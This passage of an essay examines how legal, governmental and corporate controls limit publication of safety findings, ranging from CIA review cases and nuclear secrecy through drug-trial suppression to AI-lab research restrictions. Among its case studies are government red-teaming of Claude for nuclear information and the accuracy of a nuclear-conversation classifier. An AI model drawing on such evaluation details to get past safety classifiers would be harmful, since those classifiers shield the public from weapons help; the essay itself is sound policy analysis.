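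The majority thought that Snepp had betrayed a position of trust by deciding for himself what was safe to publish. They also thought foreign sources might stop cooperating with the CIA if they learned that it couldn't control what its former officers wrote. In dissent, Justice John Paul Stevens replied that the agreement existed to protect secrets, and Snepp had revealed none. I find Stevens more persuasive on the harm, but the majority's rule still applies. A cleared scientist therefore takes a financial risk if she skips a required review, even when she is certain her draft contains nothing secret.

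*McGehee v. Casey* (1983) settled how closely judges should review a deletion. Ralph McGehee, another former CIA officer, had written an article accusing the agency of spreading false information abroad, and the CIA removed several passages as secret. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him under a test that requires judges to decide for themselves whether officials classified such passages properly. The agency must explain in reasonable detail why each deleted passage poses a risk to national security, and judges then defer heavily to that explanation.

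The court also held that an author has no constitutional right to publish properly classified information. It did not weigh the public benefit of a passage against the harm to national security. This is the biggest weakness of court review for someone with a safety finding, because she could convince a judge that her warning is very important and still lose.

In *Edgar v. Haines* (2021), five former officials and service members challenged the review systems of the CIA, the Defense Department, the National Security Agency and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. According to Justia's *Civil Rights Opinion Summaries*, they argued that the agencies gave authors no fair notice of what to submit and gave officials "sweeping discretion to suppress speech". The Fourth Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It found the systems a reasonable way to protect sensitive information,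 and clear enough about what authors must submit and what reviewers may remove. The Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal in 2022. Because the plaintiffs challenged the systems as a whole, an author can still sue over an unreasonable delay or deletion in her own case.

### What officials may classify

Each of these cases depends on whether information is properly classified, and a president largely sets the standard for classification. The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) was still the governing order on 17 August 2026, when the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which supervises the classification system, issued new appeal procedures under it.

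To classify information under the order, an authorised official must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could reasonably be expected to cause. The information must also belong to the government, come from work done by or for it, or be under its control. An official therefore can't normally classify a result from an AI company's private test just because it is alarming.

Officials may not classify information to conceal violations of law, inefficiency or administrative error, or to prevent embarrassment to a person, organisation or agency. This rule is hard to enforce because the same sentence can embarrass an official and reveal a weakness to an enemy. Roy Woodruff's letters about the X-ray laser made Edward Teller look reckless, but they also covered nuclear weapon research. A critic would have to show that whoever classified the information had no adequate security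 reason, usually without seeing the evidence for that reason.

The order also forbids officials from classifying basic scientific research that is "not clearly related to the national security". This should protect a study of how language models represent grammar, but probably not a study of how well a model breaks into computer networks, even if the scientist who ran it considers it basic research.

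Someone with authorised access can challenge a marking she believes is wrong. The order requires agencies to let an impartial official or panel review the challenge, and forbids retaliation against the challenger. If the agency doesn't answer within 120 days, she can take the matter to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel, whose members come from several departments. But she can't use this procedure for a manuscript she must submit for prepublication review. She would have to challenge the marking on the original report, preferably while she still has access to it.

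Members of the public can request a "mandatory declassification review" of a specific document. The agency must decide whether the information still needs protection, normally within a year, and a requester who loses can eventually appeal to the same panel. The panel's decisions bind the whole government unless the president overrules them. According to ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026), more than 1,200 appeals are waiting, over half of them because an agency missed a deadline. Under the August procedures, the panel will vote on whether to return such cases to the agencies and will track those it returns. This may shorten the panel's queue, but requesters may not get their documents any sooner.

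In exceptional cases, officials may also declassify information because the public interest outweighs the damage. A warning about a dangerous model might qualify, but under the order the agency decides, and an author can't demand declassification in court.

A draft that seems safe to publish may later be classified. The Pentagon classified a letter by the missile defence critic Theodore Postol after he had sent it.

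### Nuclear weapon data

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 defines "Restricted Data" as all data about the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the special nuclear material that fuels them, or the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified. People often describe this information as "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment someone writes it down, even if no official has marked the document. The definition makes no exception for people who have never worked for the government.

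Executive Order 13526 doesn't override the Atomic Energy Act, so the order's limits on classification don't directly govern Restricted Data. The Energy Department's own regulations include a similar ban on using secrecy to hide errors and a separate process for declassification.

The government tried to enforce this rule against a magazine in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance writer who had never held a clearance, had worked out the basic principle of the hydrogen bomb from published material, interviews and visits to weapons factories. He wanted to show that secrecy prevented citizens from debating nuclear policy, and *The Progressive* planned to print his article. A copy reached the Energy Department while the magazine was having it checked for accuracy, and the government sued.

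Judge Robert Warren temporarily blocked publication in March. He accepted that the article did not give instructions for building a hydrogen bomb, but thought it could help another country develop one more quickly. He reasoned that a mistaken ruling for the magazine could lead to nuclear war, while a mistaken ruling for the government would take away some of the magazine's freedom for a time.

The magazine appealed, but in September a Wisconsin newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, an amateur researcher, that contained much the same information. The government dropped the case, and *The Progressive* published the article that November. No appeals court decided whether the government can suppress weapon information that a private citizen worked out for himself.

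Suppose one of the forty transcripts contains a plausible design for part of a nuclear weapon, which the AI model assembled from public sources. On a literal reading of the Atomic Energy Act, the passage could be Restricted Data even though no government employee took part in the test. The scientist may be unable to tell, because only someone with classified knowledge can say whether the design is right. She should keep that transcript out of any draft and get advice from a lawyer or the Energy Department before showing it to anyone.

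### How an AI evaluation becomes classified

For most other subjects, an AI evaluation becomes classified because the government has contributed something to it. A weapons expert may write questions from classified knowledge. Scoring the answers can be just as sensitive. Suppose a model gives five different accounts of how a component works and an expert marks the third one correct. Anyone who reads the score sheet can now learn which account is right, even though the model wrote all five without access to classified information.

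Anthropic began testing its models with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency responsible for nuclear weapons, in April 2024. According to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024), government experts tried to get Claude 3 Sonnet to reveal dangerous nuclear information and later did the same with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first use of a leading AI model in a top secret environment.

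The public has never seen the results. Anthropic said in its May 2025 system card for the Claude 4 models that it doesn't publish them and receives only high-level metrics and guidance from the NNSA. So even a safety researcher at Anthropic may not know which questions worried the government's experts, or why.

That August, Anthropic announced a classifier, an automatic filter that flags suspicious conversations about nuclear weapons. Anthropic built it from a list the NNSA had provided after a year of testing. The list described signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy, and officials had written it at a classification level that allowed them to share it with the company. Because the NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic didn't want to share its users' chats, they tested the classifier on hundreds of artificial prompts.

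The classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about nuclear weapons and flagged none of the harmless ones, for an overall accuracy of 96.2%. Anthropic didn't spell out the share of weapons prompts in the test, but since every error was a missed weapons prompt, it must have been nearly three-quarters. Such prompts are rare in real use, so the classifier could still raise many false alarms there even though it flagged none of the few harmless prompts in the test. Anthropic found that when events in the Middle East led more people to discuss nuclear weapons, the classifier wrongly flagged conversations about the news. A later review step identified these conversations as harmless.

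Outsiders cannot examine the original tests in this way. Heidy Khlaaf, a nuclear safety specialist at the AI Now Institute, called Anthropic's promise "security theater". She argued that a model is only as good as its training data, so if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets, the classifier has nothing to protect. Rebutting her would require evidence that Claude could assemble something dangerous from public material. The NNSA's tests may have shown that it could, or that it could not. Anthropic's figures measure how well the classifier sorts prompts, so they do not address her objection.

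An AI scientist who joins tests like these should keep careful, dated records of what she already knew. If her company had first found the same weakness in unclassified tests, the records would help her show a reviewer that the finding didn't come from the government. The reviewer might still worry that a cleared author's statement would confirm a secret, but she would have evidence to use in negotiating.

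### The 2026 testing arrangements

Until this summer, most of the government's testing of AI models went through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a small unit in the Commerce Department. In May 2026, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026) reports that these agreements allow experts from several agencies to test models in classified environments, both before and after release. Companies often supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, so testers can measure what the model itself can do. CAISI had already completed more than forty evaluations. Its older partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI continue under renegotiated terms, according to *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (Axios, 2026).

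CAISI published some of its work, including research on security weaknesses in Chinese models. In June, the Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI for publishing, on the grounds that open findings help later researchers. By then, the White House had apparently told CAISI to pause public reports while officials put a new executive order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relayed this from a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources.

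President Trump had signed that order on 2 June. The Federal Register's *Executive Order 14409* (2026) directs agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the advanced cyber abilities of AI models. The director of the NSA, which conducts electronic spying and protects government networks, decides which models qualify as "covered frontier models". Developers may then give the government access to such a model for up to thirty days before they release it to other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order rules out using these provisions to create a licensing requirement.

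The order allows officials to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", but requires no public summary. A company might therefore learn that its model crossed the threshold but not be free to explain what the threshold was. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, points out that developers' own staff may not know the threshold if they lack clearances. The people who best understand a model's training could then be excluded from discussing why the government considers it dangerous.

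The government has a good reason to keep some details of its tests secret. An attacker who knew the benchmark could work out which kinds of intrusion the government can detect. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* adds that the tests may give the government an early look at useful offensive and defensive tools, and that the science is too immature for anyone to certify a model as safe. These arguments justify hiding particular tasks and vulnerabilities, but they don't explain why the public can't learn which companies took part or whether any model crossed the threshold.

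The White House finalised the testing framework by the beginning of August and has kept it confidential. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that neither the government nor the companies have to release results or even disclose that a test took place. Companies can evidently say that they took part, since OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that his company had submitted its Astra model and called the process "productive", though he didn't give a score. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the NSA's deputy director had declined in August to name any participants.

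CAISI, now renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, still isn't publishing its research, according to an Associated Press story that appears in HeadTopics' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. Two former officials told the AP that the White House had recently asked the center's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that political appointees could soften or suppress findings, although others think that closer ties to the president could bring the center more money and influence.

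A government evaluator who thinks a classified finding has been suppressed must have her text cleared before publishing it. If the finding is unclassified, she may still have to respect the nondisclosure terms that the order lets developers attach to their models. Federal law separately protects certain reports to inspectors general and Congress.

### Releasing the document itself

Sometimes the government's own document eventually becomes public, so readers don't need an insider to describe it. This happened with a study of reactor accidents by the Atomic Energy Commission, which at the time both promoted and regulated nuclear power.

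In 1957, the commission published the report WASH-740, which estimated that the worst accident at a nuclear plant might kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and cause $7 billion in property damage. Companies were soon planning much larger reactors, so in 1964 the commission asked scientists at Brookhaven National Laboratory to update the figures. They found that an accident could kill as many as 45,000 people, and in their working papers they compared the area it might affect to the state of Pennsylvania.

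The commission never completed or published the update. In 1965, it told Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy that a major accident might do more damage than the 1957 report had estimated, but was also less likely. The public got this reassuring summary without the numbers. The commission released the papers only in 1973, after critics of nuclear power requested them under the Freedom of Information Act and threatened to sue.

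Readers could now examine the study without having to trust a leaker. They could see the frightening estimates, and they could also see that the scientists had assumed an extreme failure of the plant's safety systems and had not worked out how likely it was. Minutes and letters showed that officials had worried about how the results would affect public support for nuclear power. An insider who announced only "45,000 deaths" in 1965 would have warned people earlier but given them much less evidence for judging the warning. The public waited eight years for the better evidence, while utilities ordered dozens of large reactors.

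Campaigners are now trying to obtain the government's AI testing framework in the same way. Hale (2026) reported on 3 September, in *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, that Protect Democracy, a non-profit organisation, had sued several federal agencies for it. The two sides reached an agreement that month, but according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director then declined to produce key documents. The Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records and lets agencies withhold many internal drafts, so Protect Democracy could win access to the framework's general rules but never see the benchmark or any model's score.

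## Company control over what its researchers publish

The Freedom of Information Act applies to government agencies, so nobody can use it to obtain a study that exists only in a company's files. The researcher who did the study usually needs the company's permission to publish it. Unlike the CIA's reviewers, a company can generally refuse a paper because it dislikes the conclusion.

### How companies hold back a paper

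Employers normally own what their staff produce at work, including the data, the code and the draft. An outside researcher may own her manuscript, so a company that funds her study or gives her access to a model needs a contract to control publication. Some contracts let the company approve or refuse publication. Others only let it read the draft and remove the company's confidential information. These removals should leave most conclusions unchanged, but not necessarily all of them, as METR's agreement with OpenAI showed.

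A manager then checks the science in the draft, lawyers look for secrets and for anything an opponent could use in court, and communications staff consider how journalists will report it. Any of them can ask for changes. The company may also impose an embargo, which is a fixed wait before publication.

A company can avoid disputes over publication by withholding the data. People who never see the raw results can't write an independent paper about them, so there is no paper to reject. An outside evaluator with black-box access is in much the same position.

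Delaying a paper often suppresses its findings as effectively as blocking it. A warning about an unreleased model is most useful before the release, and a six-month embargo could easily end after it. Repeated requests for revision can have the same effect, because objections that a reviewer writes in an afternoon may take the author months to answer.

### Nicotine experiments at Philip Morris

Victor DeNoble joined the tobacco company Philip Morris in 1980 to set up a laboratory that would study nicotine's effects on the brain. The company hoped to find a substitute that felt as rewarding as nicotine but put less strain on the heart. To recognise one, DeNoble and his colleague Paul Mele needed a good way to measure how rewarding a substance was.

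The researchers connected rats to a pump that could deliver nicotine into a vein, and gave each rat two levers, one that released a dose and one that did nothing. The rats kept pressing the nicotine lever, and pressed it more often when the researchers made each dose smaller. Rats that also received mecamylamine, a drug that blocks nicotine's effects in the brain, did not press the lever for nicotine. Rats that received hexamethonium, which blocks its effects only in the rest of the body, kept pressing. The researchers concluded that nicotine was rewarding because of its effects on the brain.

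*Written Direct Testimony of Victor J. DeNoble, II, Ph.D* gives a sworn account of what the company did with this result. In the autumn of 1982, DeNoble asked permission to publish. The manuscript went to his managers, the research director and, he believed, the vice president for research and the legal department in New York. They approved it in January 1983. The journal *Psychopharmacology* accepted the paper and scheduled it for September, but in July his managers told him to withdraw it. As he remembered it, they said the work was sensitive, the timing wasn't right, and they would try to publish it later.

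An executive had already asked DeNoble why he should "risk a billion dollar industry on rats pressing a lever". During 1983, company lawyers spent about six months copying the laboratory's documents because the industry expected lawsuits. In April 1984, the company closed the laboratory and told him to kill the animals. When DeNoble returned the following week to open a safe, the data was gone.

Philip Morris did encourage him to publish one experiment. Rats that had regularly received nicotine showed no change in behaviour when the researchers took it away, and a manager interpreted this in a memo as evidence against physical dependence. The experiment may have been sound, but anyone who read about it without the lever study would have been misled about what the company knew.

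DeNoble had signed a confidentiality agreement with no end date. He asked again for permission to publish in 1985, and the company refused. He and Mele then submitted two papers and presented their work at two conferences without permission. A company lawyer threatened action. One paper, on where nicotine acts in the brain, was already in press, but they withdrew the lever study for a second time.

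The public heard about the paper's forced withdrawal in 1994. In April, Deseret News reported that the journal's editor had confirmed it and that experts thought the paper would have been the first and best of its kind. According to SourceWatch's *Victor J. DeNoble*, which is based on his own biographical note, Congress released DeNoble from the agreement. He testified to a House subcommittee on 28 April.

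By then, the newspaper was reporting that DeNoble's team had found nicotine addictive five years before the US surgeon general did. DeNoble himself was more careful. He had found nicotine a weaker reward than cocaine, and had told managers that lever-pressing alone didn't prove addiction. Readers couldn't check the newspaper's account against his paper because no journal had published it. It was still unpublished when he gave evidence in the government's later lawsuit against the tobacco companies.

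### The thyroid drug trial

Philip Morris employed DeNoble, but a company can obtain the same veto over a university scientist. In 1987, the manufacturer of Synthroid, the leading drug for an underactive thyroid, asked Betty Dong of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to compare it with three competitors. Both she and the company expected Synthroid to perform better.

Each patient took all four drugs in random order, for at least six weeks per drug, and the main investigators didn't know who was taking what. By the end of 1990, Dong's team had found the drugs "bioequivalent", meaning that patients absorbed them to the same extent and at the same speed, within the limits set by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The researchers calculated that switching from Synthroid to the other drugs might save $356 million a year.

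Rennie (1997), in *Thyroid Storm*, reconstructed the dispute from letters and memos. He was a deputy editor of *JAMA*, the medical journal that had accepted Dong's paper, so he wasn't a neutral observer. Boots Pharmaceuticals, which had taken over the manufacturer, had inspected the study about three times a year without raising a serious objection. Once it saw the results, it listed scores of supposed defects. It faulted Dong, for example, for not following procedures that weren't in the protocol. UCSF investigated twice and found only trivial problems. Boots also alleged breaches of research ethics, but didn't answer when the university asked for specifics. These objections took up four years.

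*JAMA* planned to publish the paper on 25 January 1995, but twelve days earlier it received a letter from Dong withdrawing the paper. Under her 1988 contract, the data was "not to be published or otherwise released without written consent". Boots was about to be sold, and the Los Angeles Times (1997) reported that its executives invoked the clause while the paper threatened the sale. The university's rules prohibited such clauses, but no central office had checked her contract before she signed it. One university lawyer had told her the clause was unlikely to cause trouble, but a later one told her the university would not defend her team in court.

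That July, company employees published the data from Dong's team themselves. They added a correction that the team considered inappropriate, reached the opposite conclusion, and didn't acknowledge the researchers. One of the employees was an associate editor of the journal that printed their article.

The *Wall Street Journal* exposed the dispute in April 1996. In November, the FDA found that the company had broken the law in promoting Synthroid, and noted that it had not disclosed Dong's results. Within weeks, the company agreed to stop blocking the paper. *JAMA* published it in April 1997 with its content unchanged, along with an apology from the company, a letter disputing the conclusions, and replies from Dong's team.

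The company's president had claimed to have stopped "a flawed study that would have put millions of patients at risk". Rennie acknowledged that some patients' hormone levels differed between drugs even though the averages were similar, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate to switch someone who was doing well. But doctors could not weigh those differences until they had seen the study.

Rennie thought UCSF could have asked a judge for a declaratory judgment, a ruling on what the contract meant and whether the clause was reasonable. With a favourable ruling, Dong could have published without risking a lawsuit. An AI evaluator with an ambiguous agreement could ask for the same kind of ruling, though she would need money and a lawyer, and her finding would have to be one that could wait for the judge's decision.

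### Deferiprone and the duty to warn patients

Dong's result mainly concerned money, but Nancy Olivieri, a blood specialist at Toronto's Hospital for Sick Children, believed that her patients were in danger. Some had an inherited disease that required regular transfusions, which leave harmful amounts of iron in the body. Olivieri was testing deferiprone, a drug meant to remove the iron, with funding from its manufacturer, Apotex.

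In early 1996, she found signs that the drug was losing its effect over time. Apotex disagreed and saw no need to tell the patients, but the hospital's research ethics board agreed that she had to tell them. When she took steps to do so, Apotex ended both of her trials on 24 May and warned her of legal consequences if she told patients or anyone else.

Apotex's contracts with Nancy Olivieri gave it less control over publication than its legal warnings suggested. A 1993 contract gave it control over the data from one trial until a year after that trial ended. The evidence of risk came from a second trial, whose 1995 contract had no confidentiality clause. The threats still impeded Olivieri, because defending a lawsuit is expensive even with a good case. A doctors' mutual defence organisation paid for her lawyers during the first two years.

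In February 1997, she identified another possible risk, that deferiprone might worsen liver scarring. She told patients and regulators despite further legal warnings. Meanwhile, her colleague Gideon Koren reanalysed the trial data and published a conclusion that the drug was effective and safe. He disclosed neither the risks she had reported nor Apotex's funding of his research. The public learned of the dispute in August 1998.

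Three professors examined Olivieri's case for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT) and published their report in 2001. They criticised the hospital and the University of Toronto for failing to defend her. The university's inaction looked worse because it had been negotiating a large donation from Apotex. CAUT had helped to fund Olivieri's legal battles, and Apotex, the hospital and the university declined to take part in the inquiry, so its findings are not definitive. In *Supplement to the Report of the Committee of Inquiry*, Thompson, Baird and Downie later reviewed decisions by three other bodies and described her exoneration.

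The inquiry held that an investigator who reasonably believes she has found a risk must tell the trial participants, because otherwise they are no longer giving informed consent. Nancy Olivieri's duty to warn therefore didn't depend on whether she was right about deferiprone, which received a restricted European licence in 1999. AI users haven't enrolled in a trial, and an evaluation scientist may have no ethics board that can direct her to warn them. She can still argue that disagreement among experts isn't a reason for silence, but she can't base that argument on the medical duty to warn.

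### What journals and universities changed

In 2001, members of the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced in *Sponsorship, Authorship, and Accountability* that they would not publish studies if the sponsor had sole control of the data or could withhold publication. They accepted that a sponsor could review a manuscript for a defined period, such as 30 to 60 days, to allow time to file for patents. Many also planned to ask a responsible author to confirm that he or she had access to the data and had controlled the decision to publish.

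The formal requirements printed beneath the announcement were less strict, stating that editors "may choose" not to consider an article if a sponsor had asserted control over publication.

The University of Toronto had allowed sponsors to impose confidentiality for a year after a project ended. In 2001, it and its affiliated hospitals announced that they would no longer accept clauses that could deter clinical investigators from disclosing risks. The University of California already had a good rule when Dong signed her contract, but it needed someone to enforce the rule. The university had no general requirement for central review of such contracts until 1993.

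These reforms work because drug companies want to publish their trials in respected journals and be associated with respected universities. But sponsors can also hire commercial research contractors, which received 60% of the industry's research grants in 2000, compared with 40% for academic investigators, according to ICMJE. AI developers need journals less because they can publish safety results on their own websites, and they can choose evaluators who accept restrictive terms. A university scientist who tests a model can still send the contract to her research office before signing it, but a company employee doesn't have that protection.

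### Publication review at AI companies

In 2020, Timnit Gebru, who co-led a Google team on AI ethics, wrote a paper with colleagues and outside academics about the risks of large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* argued that these models use a lot of energy, reproduce prejudices from their training text, and write so fluently that people mistake the output for understanding. The paper drew mainly on published research, so confidentiality was not the obvious objection to publishing it.

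According to AIWI, Gebru had her manager's approval before executives blocked publication. Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, told staff that she had submitted the paper too late for a proper review and that it ignored recent work on reducing energy use and bias. Gebru asked who had reviewed it and set conditions for staying at the company. Google treated her message as a resignation, but she says it fired her. The paper appeared at an academic conference in March 2021, and the dispute made it much more famous.

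Google had also introduced a special review for papers on "sensitive topics". After it ousted a second prominent researcher, executives promised changes, according to a Reuters story carried by ARY News, *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*. Google was testing a questionnaire to assess each project's risks, and it expected most papers to need no extra vetting. The questionnaire would have helped researchers predict which papers might run into trouble, but the review could still end in refusal.

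Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, tightened its rules on publishing research. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) relayed a Financial Times investigation in which seven current and former DeepMind scientists described tougher vetting and more bureaucracy. According to the extract in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months, and researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that publication was worthwhile. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers barred some papers altogether.

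Much of this concerned commercial advantage, and one researcher doubted that DeepMind would now publish the work behind the transformer, the design modern language models rely on. But Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* also mentions papers that showed Google's models performing worse than others, and papers on weaknesses in OpenAI's models. A person close to DeepMind told the Financial Times that the lab doesn't block papers about security vulnerabilities. Both accounts could be true if "weaknesses" meant poor performance rather than security vulnerabilities.

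The best-known dispute at OpenAI concerns economics. Miles Brundage, who led a team that advised on readiness for advanced AI, left in October 2024. He wrote that some limits on publishing were reasonable in a company and that he had helped draft OpenAI's, but they had become too much for him. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI was disbanding his team and moving its economic researchers elsewhere.

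Tom Cunningham, an economic researcher at OpenAI, left in September 2025. A WIRED article that December, excerpted in beSpacific's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company’s Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, reported that he had found it difficult to publish high-quality research. In a message to colleagues, he described a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as an advocacy arm for the company. Four anonymous sources told WIRED that the company's growing caution had contributed to at least two departures. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, the findings OpenAI had become "more guarded" about included data on the jobs AI might replace.

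According to the news digest Briefly, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, answered in an internal memo that the company should "build solutions" as well as publish on "hard subjects". Another Briefly summary says OpenAI also pointed out that it had hired a chief economist and widened the scope of its economic research. Neither point shows whether managers blocked a particular paper because of its result. AIWI later stated as fact that OpenAI had suppressed research on negative economic effects, but it had not asked the companies involved to corroborate its case studies. The public evidence supports the weaker claim that several people close to the work thought unfavourable results had become harder to publish.

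Delaying a forecast about jobs could leave workers and governments badly prepared, but it is unlikely to put anyone in immediate physical danger. The forecast therefore has a weaker claim to override a company's wishes than a warning about weapons or an AI agent that attacks other computers. A finding's classification depends on its content, not on how much it embarrasses the company. A paper showing that Gemini writes worse code than a rival could hurt Google's reputation, while one showing that it gives more help with a biological weapon would also reveal a danger to the public.

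Companies recognise part of this distinction in their public statements. OpenAI predicted in its 2018 charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less of its research in general, but would make it more important to share work on safety, policy and standards. Anthropic said in 2023 that it wants to share safety research but generally doesn't publish work that makes models more capable, because it doesn't want to speed up the field. Neither statement sets a deadline for deciding whether a researcher can publish, or gives the researcher a way to appeal. Meta built its reputation in AI on open research, but The Information reported in October 2025 that Meta had added another layer of review for papers from FAIR, its long-established research group.

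Companies can also be slow to publish the safety reports they have promised. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available without a model card, a short document describing a model and its tests. Google said it had tested the model before release and that the card was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the system card for Deep Research, its tool for compiling reports from the web, weeks after launch.

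### Which reasons cover a bare finding

Companies defend these controls by citing competition, security, hazard and quality. Each is a good reason to withhold something. Suppose the scientist with forty transcripts asks to publish only a single sentence reporting that, in her company's tests, an unreleased model guided someone through a laboratory step that amateurs normally fail.

A competitor would learn from the researcher's finding that the model exists and is good at biology, but not how to build one. The company could reasonably ask her to wait until it announced the model. But if it announced and released the model on the same day, her warning would come too late to influence the decision to release it. Competition is therefore a reason to delay telling the public, but a poor reason to keep the finding from an official who can read it in confidence.

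Security matters more when a finding reveals a way to defeat a model's safeguards. Security researchers commonly give a company ninety days to repair a flaw before they describe it publicly, so that the company can fix it before attackers read about it but can't postpone publication forever. Her sentence doesn't describe an exploitable flaw, so the company has nothing to repair before publication.

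The sentence contains no laboratory instruction either. It might attract malicious people to the model, but that risk is small while the company controls access and can improve the safeguards. The risk would be much larger if the company had released the weights, the files that let others run the model on their own computers, because nobody can recall them.

The company's strongest argument is quality control, because readers can judge so little from a finding published without its data. The scientist's managers may be right that forty transcripts prove less than she thinks. The tester might have known more biology than she assumed, or amateurs might succeed at the step with an ordinary search engine. A reviewer who raises these points helps her, provided she can answer them and get a decision.

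Boots also presented its objections as quality control, so the researcher needs a way to tell scientific criticism from obstruction. She could ask for every objection in writing, a date for the decision, and a reviewer who has no stake in the launch. She could also compare the evidence her managers demand for a warning with what they accept for good news. If the company uses forty transcripts from another test to reassure the public in its system card, her managers will struggle to explain why forty are too few for a warning.

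## Rebuilding the argument from public evidence

If the company still refuses permission, the scientist can try to support the same conclusion without the forty transcripts. She might argue from general principles, use measurements that anyone could have made, or run a new experiment. Readers could then check all of her evidence, since none of it would be restricted. But she may have to settle for a broader or weaker conclusion, because public evidence rarely shows exactly what the transcripts showed.

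### Parnas and the missile-defence software

The computer scientist David Parnas argued from general principles against the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), the same missile defence programme that had excited Edward Teller. President Reagan wanted to make nuclear missiles "impotent and obsolete", and SDI planned to use a network of sensors and weapons under computer control. Parnas joined a panel that advised SDI on the computing. He resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent eight short essays with his letter, arguing that nobody could trust the software.

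Parnas (1985), in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems*, began with a difference between software and older kinds of engineering. A bridge that holds ten tonnes and twelve tonnes will also hold eleven, because small changes in the load cause small changes in the bridge. Engineers could trust early switching circuits because they had few enough states to test every one. A large program has far more states, and it can work in two nearly identical situations and fail in a third. In practice, programmers make it reliable by using it and repairing what breaks. Parnas recalled programmers travelling by helicopter to Navy ships to fix code, and debugging notes on the walls of trucks that had carried computers in Vietnam.

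SDI's programmers would never get that chance. They would have to write software to recognise warheads and decoys whose behaviour the enemy could change on the day of the attack. The battle might destroy some of the network's computers and sensors, and nobody could predict which. The calculations would have strict deadlines, but the amount of work would depend on how many targets arrived. Nobody could stage a realistic test beforehand, and the war would end before anyone could correct a mistake. Parnas concluded that even if the system happened to work, nobody could have good reason to believe that it would.

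Parnas needed no classified information for this argument, because Reagan had set the goal in a public speech and any system that met it would have these features, whatever its classified design. SDI's defenders therefore couldn't answer him by hinting at a secret laser. His opinions also had an obvious source in his own experience, since he had studied software engineering for more than twenty years and had worked on programs for military aircraft for eight of them. He told The New York Times (1985) that he had reached his view after the panel's first meeting. He did not object to weapons work in general and was still advising the Navy.

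John McCarthy, a computer scientist at Stanford, drafted several replies that summer. In *Computing for SDI* (1985), he wrote that no law of computer science prevented people from verifying even the most complex programs. In a draft letter, McCarthy (1985) accused the critics of speaking beyond their competence in order to help the campaign against SDI. He was right that no such law existed, but a proof shows only that a program meets its specification, and nobody could fully specify an attack the enemy had not yet designed.

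The panel that Parnas had left gave a better answer in December 1985. It thought the software was feasible if SDI chose a loose network whose parts could keep fighting separately, so that one failure wouldn't disable everything. This design reduced the problem of size, but it didn't provide a realistic test, and the parts would still need to share some information about targets.

The government never built the shield that Reagan had described, although cost, physics and the end of the Cold War also counted against it. Parnas could show that confidence in the system would be unjustified, but he couldn't show that a particular design would fail, or how often. This limit matters for anyone who copies his argument.

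### The Patriot and the "secret" article

Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had a more specific subject, the performance of the Patriot missile in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq fired modified Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and the US Army tried to shoot them down with Patriots, which were made by Raytheon. Television viewers saw what looked like one success after another. Mitchell's *Placebo Defense* (2000) recounts that President Bush visited a Raytheon factory in February and called its products "Scudbusters".

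The Army's official success rate for the Patriot fell from 96% in March 1991 to 69% in May 1991 and 59% in April 1992. Sullivan, Fenstermacher and colleagues, who examined the dispute as members of a panel appointed by the American Physical Society, give these figures in *Technical Debate over Patriot Performance in the Gulf War* (1999). The rate covered about 44 Scuds, and the Army had fired at least one Patriot at nearly all of them.

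In the winter 1991–92 issue of the journal *International Security*, Postol compared damage and casualties in Israel before and after the Patriots arrived, using reports in the Israeli media. Damage was slightly worse afterwards. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so he couldn't conclude that the Patriots had made things worse. But if they had stopped 96% of the Scuds, damage should have dropped sharply.

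Raytheon responded that the article used classified material. Postol was vulnerable to this charge because he held a security clearance as a part-time government consultant. He had also attended two classified Patriot briefings at Raytheon's headquarters, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Patriot Critic Says Pentagon Attempted to Intimidate Him*. He denied using anything he learned there. In March 1992, a Defense Department investigator visited him, told him that the Pentagon considered his published article classified, and warned that he could lose his clearance if he discussed his findings in public.

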